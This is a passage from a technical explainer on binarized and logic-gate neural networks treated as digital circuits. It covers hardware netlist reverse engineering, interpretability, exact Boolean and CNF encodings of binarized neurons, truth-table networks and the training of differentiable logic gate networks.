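# Binarized and logic-gate neural networks as trained netlists

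## Gate netlists, neural networks and what it means to reverse engineer them

In a binarized neural network (BNN), the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers that units pass on) take only two values, usually −1 and +1. A logic gate network (LGN) also replaces the arithmetic with Boolean gates such as AND or XOR. Each unit is one gate, usually with two inputs, and training chooses which gate it is. If the inputs are also bits, an engineer can write either kind of network as a digital circuit, like the circuit inside a chip, that gives the same output on every input.

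Many people suspect that ordinary neural networks are hard to explain because they compute with continuous values. Networks made of gates offer a way to test this. They also let researchers draw on the experience of hardware engineers, who have spent decades working out what undocumented circuits do.

### Gates, truth tables and a one-bit adder

A logic gate takes bits and returns a bit. AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. A truth table lists a function's output for every combination of inputs, so a function of n bits has a table with 2ⁿ rows. A two-input gate has four rows, each holding a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible two-input gates. Some chips contain lookup tables (LUTs), hardware units that store the truth table of a function of a few bits and can therefore implement any small gate.

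The standard small example is the full adder, which adds three bits: a and b, one digit from each of two numbers, and c, the carry from the column to the right. The sum lies between 0 and 3, so it needs two output bits. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) gives the adder's size as five two-input gates.

| Gate | Computes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | a XOR b | 1 if a and b differ |
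| g2 | g1 XOR c | the sum digit |
| g3 | a AND b | a carry that comes from a and b |
| g4 | g1 AND c | a carry that comes from c |
| g5 | g3 OR g4 | the carry digit |

For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, gate g1 gives 1, the sum digit is 0 and the carry digit is 1, which is binary for 2. Here are the same five gates as they might turn up in a file taken from a chip:

```
t4 = t1 AND t3
t5 = t2 AND t6
t6 = t1 XOR t3
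t7 = t4 OR t5
t8 = t2 XOR t6
outputs: t7, t8
```

This is a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, with no record of the design's purpose or modules. The computation is unchanged, but the description has lost the information that t2 is a carry from elsewhere, that t7 counts for twice as much as t8, and that the signals represent numbers at all.

Different netlists can also compute the same function. The wires t4 and t5 can never both be 1, because t4 = 1 requires t1 = t3 = 1, which makes t6 and therefore t5 equal to 0. OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1, so circuit optimization software may put an XOR at t7 without changing any output. An analyst who expects an OR where the two sources of carry meet would then find an XOR instead.

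The trouble grows with circuit size. According to Goncharov and colleagues, a circuit that adds two n-bit numbers needs 5n − 3 gates, or 157 for 32-bit numbers. The truth table for the 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 quintillion, which is too many to be useful. Binarized networks rely heavily on a related operation, the popcount, which counts the ones in a group of bits. For 16 bits, the textbook arrangement of adders takes 63 gates, and Goncharov and colleagues show a circuit with 59. The smaller circuit saves gates by carrying some pairs of digits p and q as p and p XOR q, where the textbook version carries p and q themselves. Some of its wires therefore hold no digit of any partial sum and make sense only together with a partner wire, so even the circuit's designer could not explain it one wire at a time in the obvious way.

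### From the chip to its netlist, and from the netlist to its purpose

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) divides the reverse engineering of a chip into two steps, netlist extraction and specification discovery. Extraction is mostly physical work. An analyst removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer, images each layer with an electron microscope, and uses software to stitch the images together and recognize gates and wires. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a configuration file turns into a particular circuit, the analyst only needs to obtain and decode the file. Specification discovery starts from the netlist and aims for a partial or full understanding of what the chip does.

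Extraction is expensive and increasingly difficult on modern chips, but it has a right answer, because the chip contains a definite set of gates and wires. Discovery has no formal definition, and its goal depends on who is asking. Azriel and colleagues remark that the specification of a complex chip "rather resembles a story", and that defining full understanding is not exactly an engineering question.

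Most of the information an analyst would need for that story is also gone. Designers write hardware in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), with named modules, integers and operations such as addition. According to *RTLREX* (2026), synthesis, the automatic translation of this code into gates, preserves the function but can obscure the original arithmetic and control structure. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) had to reconstruct the module hierarchy, the grouping of bits into numbers, the order of bits within each number, the division between logic that processes data and logic that controls the processing, and the meaning of the values.

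Their own target was an FPGA in the iPhone 7, called Maggie in Apple's firmware. A conversion tool turned its configuration file into a netlist of 5,046 gates, 3,241 of them lookup tables, with 36 faulty connections that the team later repaired by hand. They already knew from leaked schematics, firmware and patents that the chip drives the phone's haptic feedback. But they still had to work out much of the control logic manually, because large parts of the netlist formed a single group in which every gate can influence every other, and they found no existing method that could separate it.

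Progress is also hard to measure. Azriel and colleagues warn that the natural score, the share of gates the analyst has identified, can mislead. Regular arithmetic blocks are easy to spot and make up much of the gate count, while the irregular control logic is a small fraction of the gates but probably holds more of the information. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering and found that most netlist work concentrated on the early stages, where analysts group gates and match the groups to known components. For interpreting the recovered algorithm in its setting, which they call sensemaking, they found only manual analysis by experts.

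### What a neuron computes and what interpretability looks for

A unit in an ordinary neural network, a neuron, takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the units before it and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The weights w and the offset b come from training. The function f is a fixed nonlinearity, often one that returns its argument when positive and 0 otherwise. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on examples, so no person decides what each neuron is for.

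Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover human-understandable algorithms from a neural network's weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes decomposition as the first step, in which researchers divide the network into parts before trying to identify the role of each. Neurons, though the obvious choice, are often bad parts to use because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features with no evident connection. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French.

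The usual explanation is superposition. A network is in superposition when it represents n features in m dimensions with n > m, in the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so features have to share units. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature pushes the pair of activations in its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. A feature is read off by projecting the activations onto its direction and replacing negative results with 0. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which become 0, so all three readings are correct. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1, an error called interference. The arrangement is useful if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. But a person who examines one neuron at a time sees a unit that responds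 to all three features.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, or about eight per neuron, and that each feature had a single recognizable meaning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, since they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

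### Where the two tasks match and where they part

In both cases the analyst has every part and every connection, and can run the system on any input and inspect any internal value, but does not know what the parts are for. An analyst studying a neural network has an advantage. Karadağ and colleagues complain that almost all netlist algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which extraction from real chips seldom produces, whereas a file of trained weights is complete and correct from the outset. Many networks also keep no memory between inputs, while chips contain storage elements that make their behaviour depend on earlier inputs.

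The differences between chips and neural networks matter more than the similarities. A wire in a chip carries one of two values, while an activation can take any of billions. A gate in a typical netlist has a handful of inputs, while a neuron may have hundreds or thousands. A chip also has a designer, so when an analyst groups 32 wires into an integer, that integer was already in the designer's code, and in a benchmark the analyst can check the grouping against it. Training produces no such code to check against, and there may be no short account of how the network works.

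Trained Boolean networks allow these differences to be studied separately. A BNN gives up continuous values but can keep dense connections, while an LGN gives up both. Neither has a designer. If an LGN turned out to be easy to understand, that would be evidence that continuous values or dense connections make ordinary neural networks hard to understand. If it was still hard to understand, the lack of a designer would seem to be the larger part of the difficulty.

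### Exactness, checkability and readability

"Understanding a network" can mean several things, and once the network is a circuit, we can have one without the others. A description is *exact* if it computes the same output as the deployed network on every input. A network is *checkable* if an algorithm can, in practice, prove or refute a stated property of it. A description is *readable* if a person can say what the parts do and use that to predict the network's behaviour.

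The unlabelled adder is exact, as anyone can confirm from its eight input combinations. Its checkability comes from a translation into conjunctive normal form (CNF), a formula that is an AND of clauses, each clause an OR of variables or their negations. Every gate turns into a few clauses. For t4 = t1 AND t3 they are

(¬t4 ∨ t1), (¬t4 ∨ t3), (t4 ∨ ¬t1 ∨ ¬t3),

and all three hold exactly when t4 has the value the gate would give it. An OR gate also takes three clauses and an XOR gate four, so the whole adder becomes 17 clauses over eight variables. The formula grows in proportion to the number of gates, unlike the truth table.

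A SAT solver is a program that finds values making such a formula true or proves that none exist. To prove that t7 is 1 whenever t1 and t3 both are, one adds the opposite, t1 = 1, t3 = 1 and t7 = 0, to the formula and runs the solver. The AND clauses force t4 = 1, and the OR gate then forces t7 = 1, which contradicts t7 = 0. No values satisfy the formula, so the claim holds whatever the value of t2. The same method can prove that two circuits are equal. The solver searches for an input on which any of their outputs differ, and if none exists, the circuits compute the same function. This could confirm, for instance, that the adder gives the same outputs with an XOR at t7 as with an OR.

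The definition needs the words "in practice" because satisfiability is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. Solvers are often much faster than that, but Azriel and colleagues note that a solver can fail even on small problems when the two circuits have no matching internal points, as with two different multiplier designs.

None of this explains the circuit's purpose, which is to add three bits, so that 2·t7 + t8 = t1 + t2 + t3. Someone who knows this can predict all eight outputs without tracing a gate, and can see that the order of the inputs doesn't matter and that t7 probably feeds another adder. With only the netlist, they would have to simulate the circuit to get the outputs, and simulating every input becomes impractical long before a circuit has 157 gates and 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A description can also be readable without being exact. For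 example, "t8 is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is easy to follow and correct for seven of the eight input combinations, but wrong when all three inputs are 1.

In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) had language models rewrite anonymous netlists of real designs as RTL code, and used formal tools to prove each result equivalent to its netlist. Because a gate-by-gate copy would pass this check too, they also required the rewrite to remove more than 60% of the Boolean operators. Their system met both requirements in 17 of 21 pairings of a model with a design, on circuits of up to 1,648 gates. Models given the whole netlist in one prompt succeeded in 6 of the 21. In separate runs, the system recovered a 4,909-gate circuit in one of four attempts.

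They then tested comprehension directly, using 42 versions of one small controller, all proven equivalent. They asked a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 19 questions about the controller's behaviour. It answered 44% correctly on versions close to the raw netlist and 82 to 87% on versions with at least 40% of the operators removed, against 79% for the designer's own code. Since the versions were equivalent, the difference came from their form alone. The test used one design and one language model, so it is weak evidence about human readers. A second result from Efe and colleagues points the same way. When they changed how another circuit encodes its stored values without changing its behaviour, the same model recovered it from the whole netlist in only one attempt out of ten, down from ten out of ten.

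## Exact Boolean formulas from binarized and truth-table networks

An engineer can turn a trained network into an exact Boolean formula in two ways. If the weights and activations are binary, each neuron reduces to a count, and circuits for counting are well known. If each unit has only a few binary inputs, its truth table is small enough to write out in full, whatever arithmetic the unit uses.

### A binarized neuron counts matches

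During training, a BNN usually stores a real number for each weight but uses only its sign to compute outputs. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so it has no useful gradient. The common workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes gradients as if the sign function returned its input unchanged. After training, the real numbers are discarded and only their signs are kept as weights.

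Take a neuron with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, all −1 or +1. The product wᵢxᵢ is +1 when input and weight are equal and −1 when they differ. If m of the n inputs match their weights, the sum of the products is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. With a bias b, the neuron outputs +1, or fires, when 2m − n + b ≥ 0, which means

m ≥ (n − b)/2.

The weights are a stored pattern, and the neuron fires when enough of its inputs match it. In hardware, −1 becomes the bit 0, and an XNOR gate compares each input with its weight, returning 1 when the two are equal. *FracBNN* (2020) describes the multiplications and additions of a binary layer as an XNOR followed by a popcount. Once the weights are fixed, the XNOR gates are unnecessary, because each input can be wired to the counter directly if its weight is +1 and inverted if its weight is −1.

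Most BNNs also contain batch normalization, a step between the sum and the sign function that rescales each neuron's sum y (bias included) to

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y recorded in training, and α and γ are trained numbers. All four are real, which looks like a problem for a Boolean formula. But the neuron only needs to know whether z ≥ 0. For positive α this is the same as

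2m − n ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the right side up to the next whole number changes no output. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) use this step in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* to remove every real number from the hidden layers. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the neuron fires when the count is low enough. If α is zero, the output is constant.

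In their example, a neuron has weights (+1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side comes to about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. With two inputs, the weighted sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron fires unless the sum is −2, which happens only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. The neuron is therefore the single gate x₁ OR (NOT x₂), and its five real parameters have no other effect on its output. Hardware designers use the same shortcut. *BinaryCoP* (2021), which follows the FINN framework for running BNNs on FPGAs, replaces batch normalization with a comparison against a stored threshold.

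### Five inputs written as terms and as gates

Now take the weights (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) and bias 0. The rule above gives m ≥ 2.5, so the neuron fires when at least 3 of its 5 inputs match. Writing 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, this means that at least three of the literals x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄ and ¬x₅ are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. There are ten ways to choose three literals from five, so the neuron is the OR of ten terms:

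```
x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3      x1 ∧ x4 ∧ ¬x5
x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x4      ¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4
x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x5     ¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ ¬x5
x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4       ¬x2 ∧ x4 ∧ ¬x5
x1 ∧ x3 ∧ ¬x5      x3 ∧ x4 ∧ ¬x5
```

Implementing this directly with two-input gates takes 20 ANDs and 9 ORs. Counting the true literals takes fewer gates. One full adder adds the first three literals, and a second adds the resulting sum bit to the remaining two. A half adder, which adds two bits with one XOR and one AND, then combines the two carries.

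```
g1  = x1 XNOR x2
g2  = g1 XOR x3
g3  = x1 AND (NOT x2)
g4  = g1 AND x3
g5  = g3 OR g4           carry from inputs 1 to 3
g6  = g2 XOR x4
g7  = g6 XNOR x5         ones digit of the count
g8  = g2 AND x4
g9  = g6 AND (NOT x5)
g10 = g8 OR g9           second carry
g11 = g5 XOR g10         twos digit
g12 = g5 AND g10         fours digit
g13 = g11 AND g7
g14 = g12 OR g13         output
```

The last two gates check whether the count is at least 3, which is true if its fours digit is 1 or if its twos and ones digits are both 1. The negative weights need no extra gates, because XNOR and AND-NOT are two-input gates. For the input (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1), inputs 1, 3 and 5 match, g7 and g11 are 1, g12 is 0, and the output is 1. The original arithmetic gives the same output, since 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 ≥ 0.

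The neuron's 14 gates can be reduced to 13 by using a smaller circuit to add five bits. In *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement*, Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin (2021) gave a program the standard 12-gate circuit for this addition, and within seconds it found one with 11 gates, the known optimum.

The gap between the number of terms and the number of gates widens as neurons get larger. A neuron that reads a whole image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 inputs. With bias 0 it needs 392 matches, so the number of terms is the number of ways to choose 392 inputs from 784, about 3 × 10²³⁴. A counting circuit is far smaller. Each full adder uses five gates to replace three bits with two, so 774 full adders reduce 784 bits to a ten-bit count. With a few half adders and a short comparison, the neuron takes about 3,900 gates, or five per input. Kulikov and colleagues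 cite a best known design that uses roughly 4.5 gates per input, and a proof that no circuit can compute the count with fewer than about 2.5.

### Cardinality constraints and their encodings

A condition such as "at least k of these literals are true" is a cardinality constraint. A binarized neuron needs a version tied to its output y,

y ↔ (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ k),

which Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, call a conditional cardinality constraint. An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses, so someone has to translate the constraint into CNF.

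For five inputs the translation can be direct. At least three literals are true exactly when every group of three contains a true one, so ten clauses can enforce that y = 1 requires at least three matches. Ten more enforce that y = 0 requires fewer than three. For 784 inputs the direct translation is impractical because, like the list of terms, it would be far too long, so an encoding has to introduce extra variables that hold intermediate results.

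The sequential counter, which Narodytska and colleagues use, is one standard encoding. It keeps a grid of variables r(i, j), each meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true". The clauses follow from one observation. At least j of the first i literals are true if at least j of the first i − 1 already were, or if j − 1 of them were and literal i is true as well:

r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

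The first column needs only r(i, 1) ↔ lᵢ ∨ r(i−1, 1). In the first row, r(1, 1) equals l₁ and every other entry is 0. The neuron's output is the last entry, r(n, k). For the example input above, the five literals are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the grid is as follows.

| Literals read | At least 1 true | At least 2 true | At least 3 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
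| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grid has nk cells, which is a lot when the threshold is about half the number of inputs. The adder circuit can serve as a much smaller encoding, with one variable and three or four clauses per gate.

| Way of writing the neuron | 5 inputs, threshold 3 | 784 inputs, threshold 392 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with no extra variables | 20 clauses | about 6 × 10²³⁴ clauses |
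| Sequential counter | 15 extra variables, 50 clauses | about 307,000 extra variables, 1.2 million clauses |
| Adders | 13 extra variables, 47 clauses | about 3,900 extra variables, 13,000 clauses |
| Native constraint | 1 constraint | 1 constraint |

The sequential counter is larger than the adder circuit, but it lets a solver deduce more. Solvers rely on unit propagation, the rule that when all literals of a clause but one are false, the last must be true. Suppose the first three inputs of the five-input neuron match, so the output must be 1 whatever the other two are. In the sequential counter, propagation sets r(3, 3), then r(4, 3), then the output r(5, 3) to 1. In the adder circuit, propagation fixes g2 and g5 and then stops, because every later gate still depends on x₄ or x₅. The solver then has to try values for these two inputs, even though they can't affect the output here.

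Other encodings lie between these in size. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses cardinality networks, circuits that sort the literals so that the true ones come first. The constraint then holds if the k-th sorted output is 1. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) report that the number of variables and clauses in this encoding grows as n log² k, compared with nk for the sequential counter.

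The method in the last row of the table uses no clauses. A solver can store the neuron as a list of n literals, a threshold k and an output, and count how many literals are true and how many are false. Once k literals are true it sets the output to 1, and once n − k + 1 are false it sets the output to 0. If the output is already known, the solver can use the counts to fix the remaining inputs in the same way. Jia and Rinard built a solver of this kind, and Yang and colleagues added proofs that a separate program can check. Solvers that accept whole-number inequalities can also work without a counter. Jia and Rinard's general formula turns the five-input neuron into the pair of inequalities 3y ≤ l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅ ≤ 2 + 3y.

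### From one neuron to a network

The formula for a whole network joins the formulas of its neurons with AND, using the output variables of one layer as the inputs of the next. The output layer has no sign function. It computes a score for each class, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score. Narodytska and colleagues compare scores in pairs. An input with the same weight for both classes cancels out of the difference between their scores, so each comparison is again a cardinality constraint, over only the inputs whose weights differ. Fully ranking ten classes takes 45 comparisons, but checking whether any wrong class can outscore the right one takes only nine.

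Their test network classified MNIST images and two harder variants. It had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons and about 198,000 binary weights, or around a million gates at five per weight. Each formula they gave to the solver encoded whether a small change to one image could change the network's output. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million and 12 million.

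These figures understate the size of the formula for the network itself. By the table's count, 200 first-layer neurons with thresholds near 392 would alone need about 61 million counter variables. Narodytska and colleagues note that formula size depends on the thresholds and on the pixel values. Presumably most pixels keep the same binarized value under the small changes being tested, so they enter the formula as constants and much of the first layer simplifies away. This simplification would not apply to a question about all possible images.

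At about the same time, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues published a different construction in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017). They treat the BNN as hardware from the start. Each neuron becomes a circuit module that applies XNOR, counts the ones and compares the count with half the number of inputs. The bias becomes an extra input that is always +1. Another module computes the property under test. Existing chip-design programs then convert the combined circuit to CNF.

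Cheng and colleagues' main contribution is to share counting between neurons. All neurons in a layer read the same inputs, so two neurons with equal weights on some group of inputs have the same number of matches in that group, and one counter can serve both. In general, if a set I of neurons has the same weights on a set J of inputs, sharing saves (|I| − 1) · |J| input countings. In their small example, neurons 1 and 2 agree on two inputs and neurons 2 and 3 agree on four others, so sharing saves 6 of the 18 countings that the three neurons would otherwise need. Such overlaps are common because two neurons with unrelated binary weights still agree on about half their inputs. They prove that finding even the single best group to share is NP-hard, so they use a fast greedy search.

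They report network sizes and solving times but no counts of variables or clauses. Their largest network classified traffic signs from 2,352 binary inputs, using three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. At five gates per weight, it would need about 22 million gates before sharing. The plain encoding ran out of memory, while the shared version was small enough to solve. But sharing makes the circuit harder for a person to read, because a shared counter belongs to no particular neuron and the search chose its group of inputs to save gates.

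Joining exact formulas can remove some of their useful properties. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compiles each neuron into a tractable circuit, which makes it possible to answer certain questions efficiently, such as how many inputs turn the output on. Wiring these circuits together represents the network exactly, but the combined circuit may no longer be tractable. The method must then compile the combined circuit into a tractable one, which can take a lot of computation.

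### The layers that often stay non-binary

Usually only the middle layers of a binarized neural network (BNN) are fully binarized. According to Jia and Rinard, the first layer usually takes floating-point or fixed-point inputs, such as grey levels, and the last layer omits the sign function to produce real-valued scores. An exact Boolean formula for the whole network must account for both of these layers.

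For the first layer, Cheng and colleagues reduced each MNIST pixel to one bit before training. Narodytska and colleagues put an extra normalization and sign step in front of the network, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jia and Rinard kept more of the image by rounding each pixel to a limited number of levels and writing the level as a thermometer code, in which the ones always come first. Levels 0 to 3 become 000, 100, 110 and 111. The level equals the number of ones, so a weighted sum of pixels is still a count, but over more literals.

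Comparing two classes in the last layer gives a plain count only if their scores have the same scale. Batch normalization usually gives each class its own scale, so Jia and Rinard restricted it to a single scale for the whole layer.

If the designer leaves the first layer in floating point, the exact formula covers only the layers after it. Floating-point arithmetic can also be translated into gates, since processors are made of gates, but Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues estimate in *Truth Table Net* that one addition or multiplication of 32-bit numbers takes around 1,000 gates. A binarized weight takes about five gates.

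### Small units written out as tables

Counting works because a binarized neuron can compute only a narrow range of functions. A neuron with five inputs has 32 possible weight patterns and five useful thresholds, so it can compute 160 functions plus the two constants. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, Boolean functions of five inputs, and a binarized neuron cannot compute even some simple ones, such as the XOR of two inputs.

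The alternative is to allow any arithmetic inside a unit but limit the number of input bits. *LogicNets* (2020) uses the fact that an artificial neuron whose inputs and outputs have few bits is equivalent to a truth table. Running the neuron on all 2ˣ combinations of its X input bits and recording the outputs gives an exact table. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) gives its size as 64 rows for 6 input bits and 1,048,576 for 20. The 784-input neuron would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, which is too many to compute, so networks of this type must be sparse, with each neuron taking only a few inputs.

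Benamira and colleagues built an image network, Truth Table Net (TTnet), on this principle. Its basic unit is a filter, a small function applied in the same way at every position in the image. Each filter takes at most 16 bits as input and returns one bit. Internally it uses real-valued weights and a nonlinear step, so gradient descent can train it much like an ordinary network. After training, computing a filter's complete truth table takes at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 evaluations and less than a millisecond. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard minimization method, then finds the smallest CNF for tables of up to 12 inputs. For 13 to 16 inputs, they use a compact CNF that may not be the smallest. The time needed to tabulate a filter does not depend on the depth or width of the rest of the network.

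They work through a filter with four input bits, x₀ to x₃. It applies four sets of three weights to the windows (x₀, x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂, x₃), replaces negative results with 0, combines the eight numbers with eight further weights, and returns 1 if the total is positive. On the input 0001 the first window contributes nothing. The second gives 3, 4, 0 and 3, and the weights −5, 4, 0 and 0 turn these into −15 + 16 = 1, so the output is 1. On the other 15 inputs the total is zero or negative. The filter's 20 weights therefore amount to

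¬x₀ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃.

This formula is short enough to read at a glance, and it holds for every input. In this small case the truth table removed the arithmetic, whereas the counting circuit for a binarized neuron still performs it in logic gates. A filter with 16 inputs may have no formula this short.

### Conversions that approximate

Many methods that turn a network into a logic circuit do not reproduce the network exactly. In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020) start from an ordinary network with real-valued weights and round its activations to a few bits. For every neuron, they train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the neuron's rounded output from the rounded outputs of the previous layer. They translate each forest into logic, where a path through a tree is an AND of conditions, and connect the pieces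 in the shape of the original network. A chip-design program then converts the result into an AND-inverter graph, a circuit made only of two-input ANDs and inverters.

Converting the forest to logic is exact, but converting a neuron to a forest is approximate because the forest is a new model fitted to examples. The forest may match the neuron on the activations that occurred in training, but it can differ on other combinations, and errors in one layer carry into the next. Brudermueller and colleagues consider the forest's ability to differ from the neuron an advantage, because a tree ignores inputs that made no difference in the training data and may therefore generalize better.

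Their circuits can be much less accurate than the original networks. One of their networks predicted whether patients with gastrointestinal bleeding needed hospital treatment, with 85.93% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%. The circuits from the forests scored 56.29% and 59.27%, depending on the rounding. For a smaller network on the same task, one circuit matched the network's score of 83.28%. Equal scores don't prove that the circuit and network compute the same function, because they could make the same number of mistakes on different patients.

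Brudermueller and colleagues also translated the networks directly, with a multiplier for each weight and adders for the sums. The resulting circuit exactly computes the rounded network, which differs from the original. For the smaller network, with only 12 hidden neurons, the circuit scored 70.36% with 7-bit numbers and recovered the full 83.28% with 18-bit numbers, using 123,389 AND gates. More bits don't always help, since the direct circuit for their other network scored 52.48% with 6 bits but 45.20% with 12.

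Exactness therefore depends on which network is deployed. A BNN is binary when deployed, so its formula agrees with it on every input. If a hospital deployed one of the forest circuits, a proof about the circuit would apply to the system in use, but not necessarily to the network the circuit came from. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) extracts rules equivalent to a trained TTnet and shortens them without losing that equivalence. It then uses a correlation measure to reduce the number of rules, which may lower accuracy, and the resulting rules only approximate the model.

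### Why an exact formula can be mostly adders

The 784-input neuron takes about 3,900 gates, but training set only 784 signs and one threshold, fewer than 800 bits in all. The signs determine which input wires are inverted, and the threshold determines the last few gates. The rest is a standard counter. The neuron modules of Cheng and colleagues all have the same structure and differ only in their weights and biases. The native constraint of Yang and colleagues fits everything the neuron learned on one line. They remark that clause formulas easily reach millions of variables for networks of only a few hundred neurons, and nearly all of those variables belong to counters.

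The counters also contain signals that exist only because of the arbitrary order of the inputs, though an analyst might take them for something the network detects. In the 14-gate circuit, g5 is 1 when at least two of the first three inputs match their weights. If the first adder had taken inputs 1, 4 and 5, the circuit would compute the same function, but no gate would hold that signal. The same is true of most cells in a sequential counter, where "the first i literals" depends on the order in which the pixels were listed.

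Truth tables avoid this problem inside each unit, because a table depends only on the function, not on how it is computed. But the network still has to combine the tables' outputs into a decision. TTnet does this with an ordinary linear layer with low-precision weights, which Benamira and colleagues, following earlier work, leave out of their gate counts for MNIST. They count 34,000 gates in the small model's tables and separately estimate 360,000 for its final layer. For the larger model, the figures are 188,000 and 2.9 million. In both models, the arithmetic for combining the tables' outputs would make up more than nine-tenths of the complete circuit.

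## Networks trained directly as logic gates

Most of the gates in a binarized network's circuit form adders, which training does not change. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues removed the arithmetic and let training choose the gates. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because bits and gate choices cannot change by small amounts. Gradient-free methods, such as evolutionary search, become infeasible beyond small networks. Petersen and colleagues therefore train a continuous version of the circuit, called a relaxation, and convert it to logic gates at the end.

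### From pixels to class scores

Their smallest network for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, takes photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A thermometer code with fixed thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 turns each value into three bits, so 0.6 becomes 110, and a photograph becomes 32 × 32 × 3 × 3 = 9,216 bits. Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, later trained the thresholds along with the gates. On JSC, a benchmark from particle physics, five bits per value with trained thresholds gave about the same accuracy as 20 bits with thresholds set from the distribution of the data.

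The bits pass through four layers of 12,000 gates each. Every gate takes two inputs from the previous layer, chosen at random before training. The wiring then stays fixed, and a program can regenerate it from the random seed, so the trained network can be stored as one choice among 16 gates at each of the 48,000 positions. At four bits per choice, it takes up 24 kilobytes.

Because each gate has only two inputs, each signal depends on a small part of the network's input. A signal's fan-in cone is the set of gates and input bits that can affect it. For an output of the fourth layer, the cone contains at most 15 gates, including the output gate, and 2⁴ = 16 of the 9,216 input bits.

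The last layer's 12,000 outputs form ten groups of 1,200, one per class. A class's score is the number of ones in its group, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. With only one output gate per class, each score would be 0 or 1 and many classes would tie. During training the outputs are fractions, and the score is their sum divided by a constant called the temperature, which keeps large sums from making the predictions overconfident.

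The circuit therefore still needs adders at its end. At about five gates per counted bit, the ten counters take some 60,000 gates, more than the 48,000 trained ones. Petersen and colleagues do not include the counters in the 48,000 operations they report for this network. Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks*, also note that the counting circuit can be as large as the network. For very small chips, they replace it with a few more layers of trained lookup tables, each narrower than the last.

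### One gate during training

During training, every wire carries a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the wire's bit is 1. Each gate's formula gives the probability that its output is 1 if its two inputs are independent. For example, the AND of inputs a and b becomes ab, the probability that both are 1. The table lists eight gates. The other eight are their negations, whose formulas are 1 minus the ones shown.

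| Gate | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Formula | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ab | 0.18 |
| a AND (NOT b) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | a − ab | 0.72 |
| a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | a | 0.90 |
| (NOT a) AND b | 0, 1, 0, 0 | b − ab | 0.02 |
| b | 0, 1, 0, 1 | b | 0.20 |
| a XOR b | 0, 1, 1, 0 | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 |
| a OR b | 0, 1, 1, 1 | a + b − ab | 0.92 |

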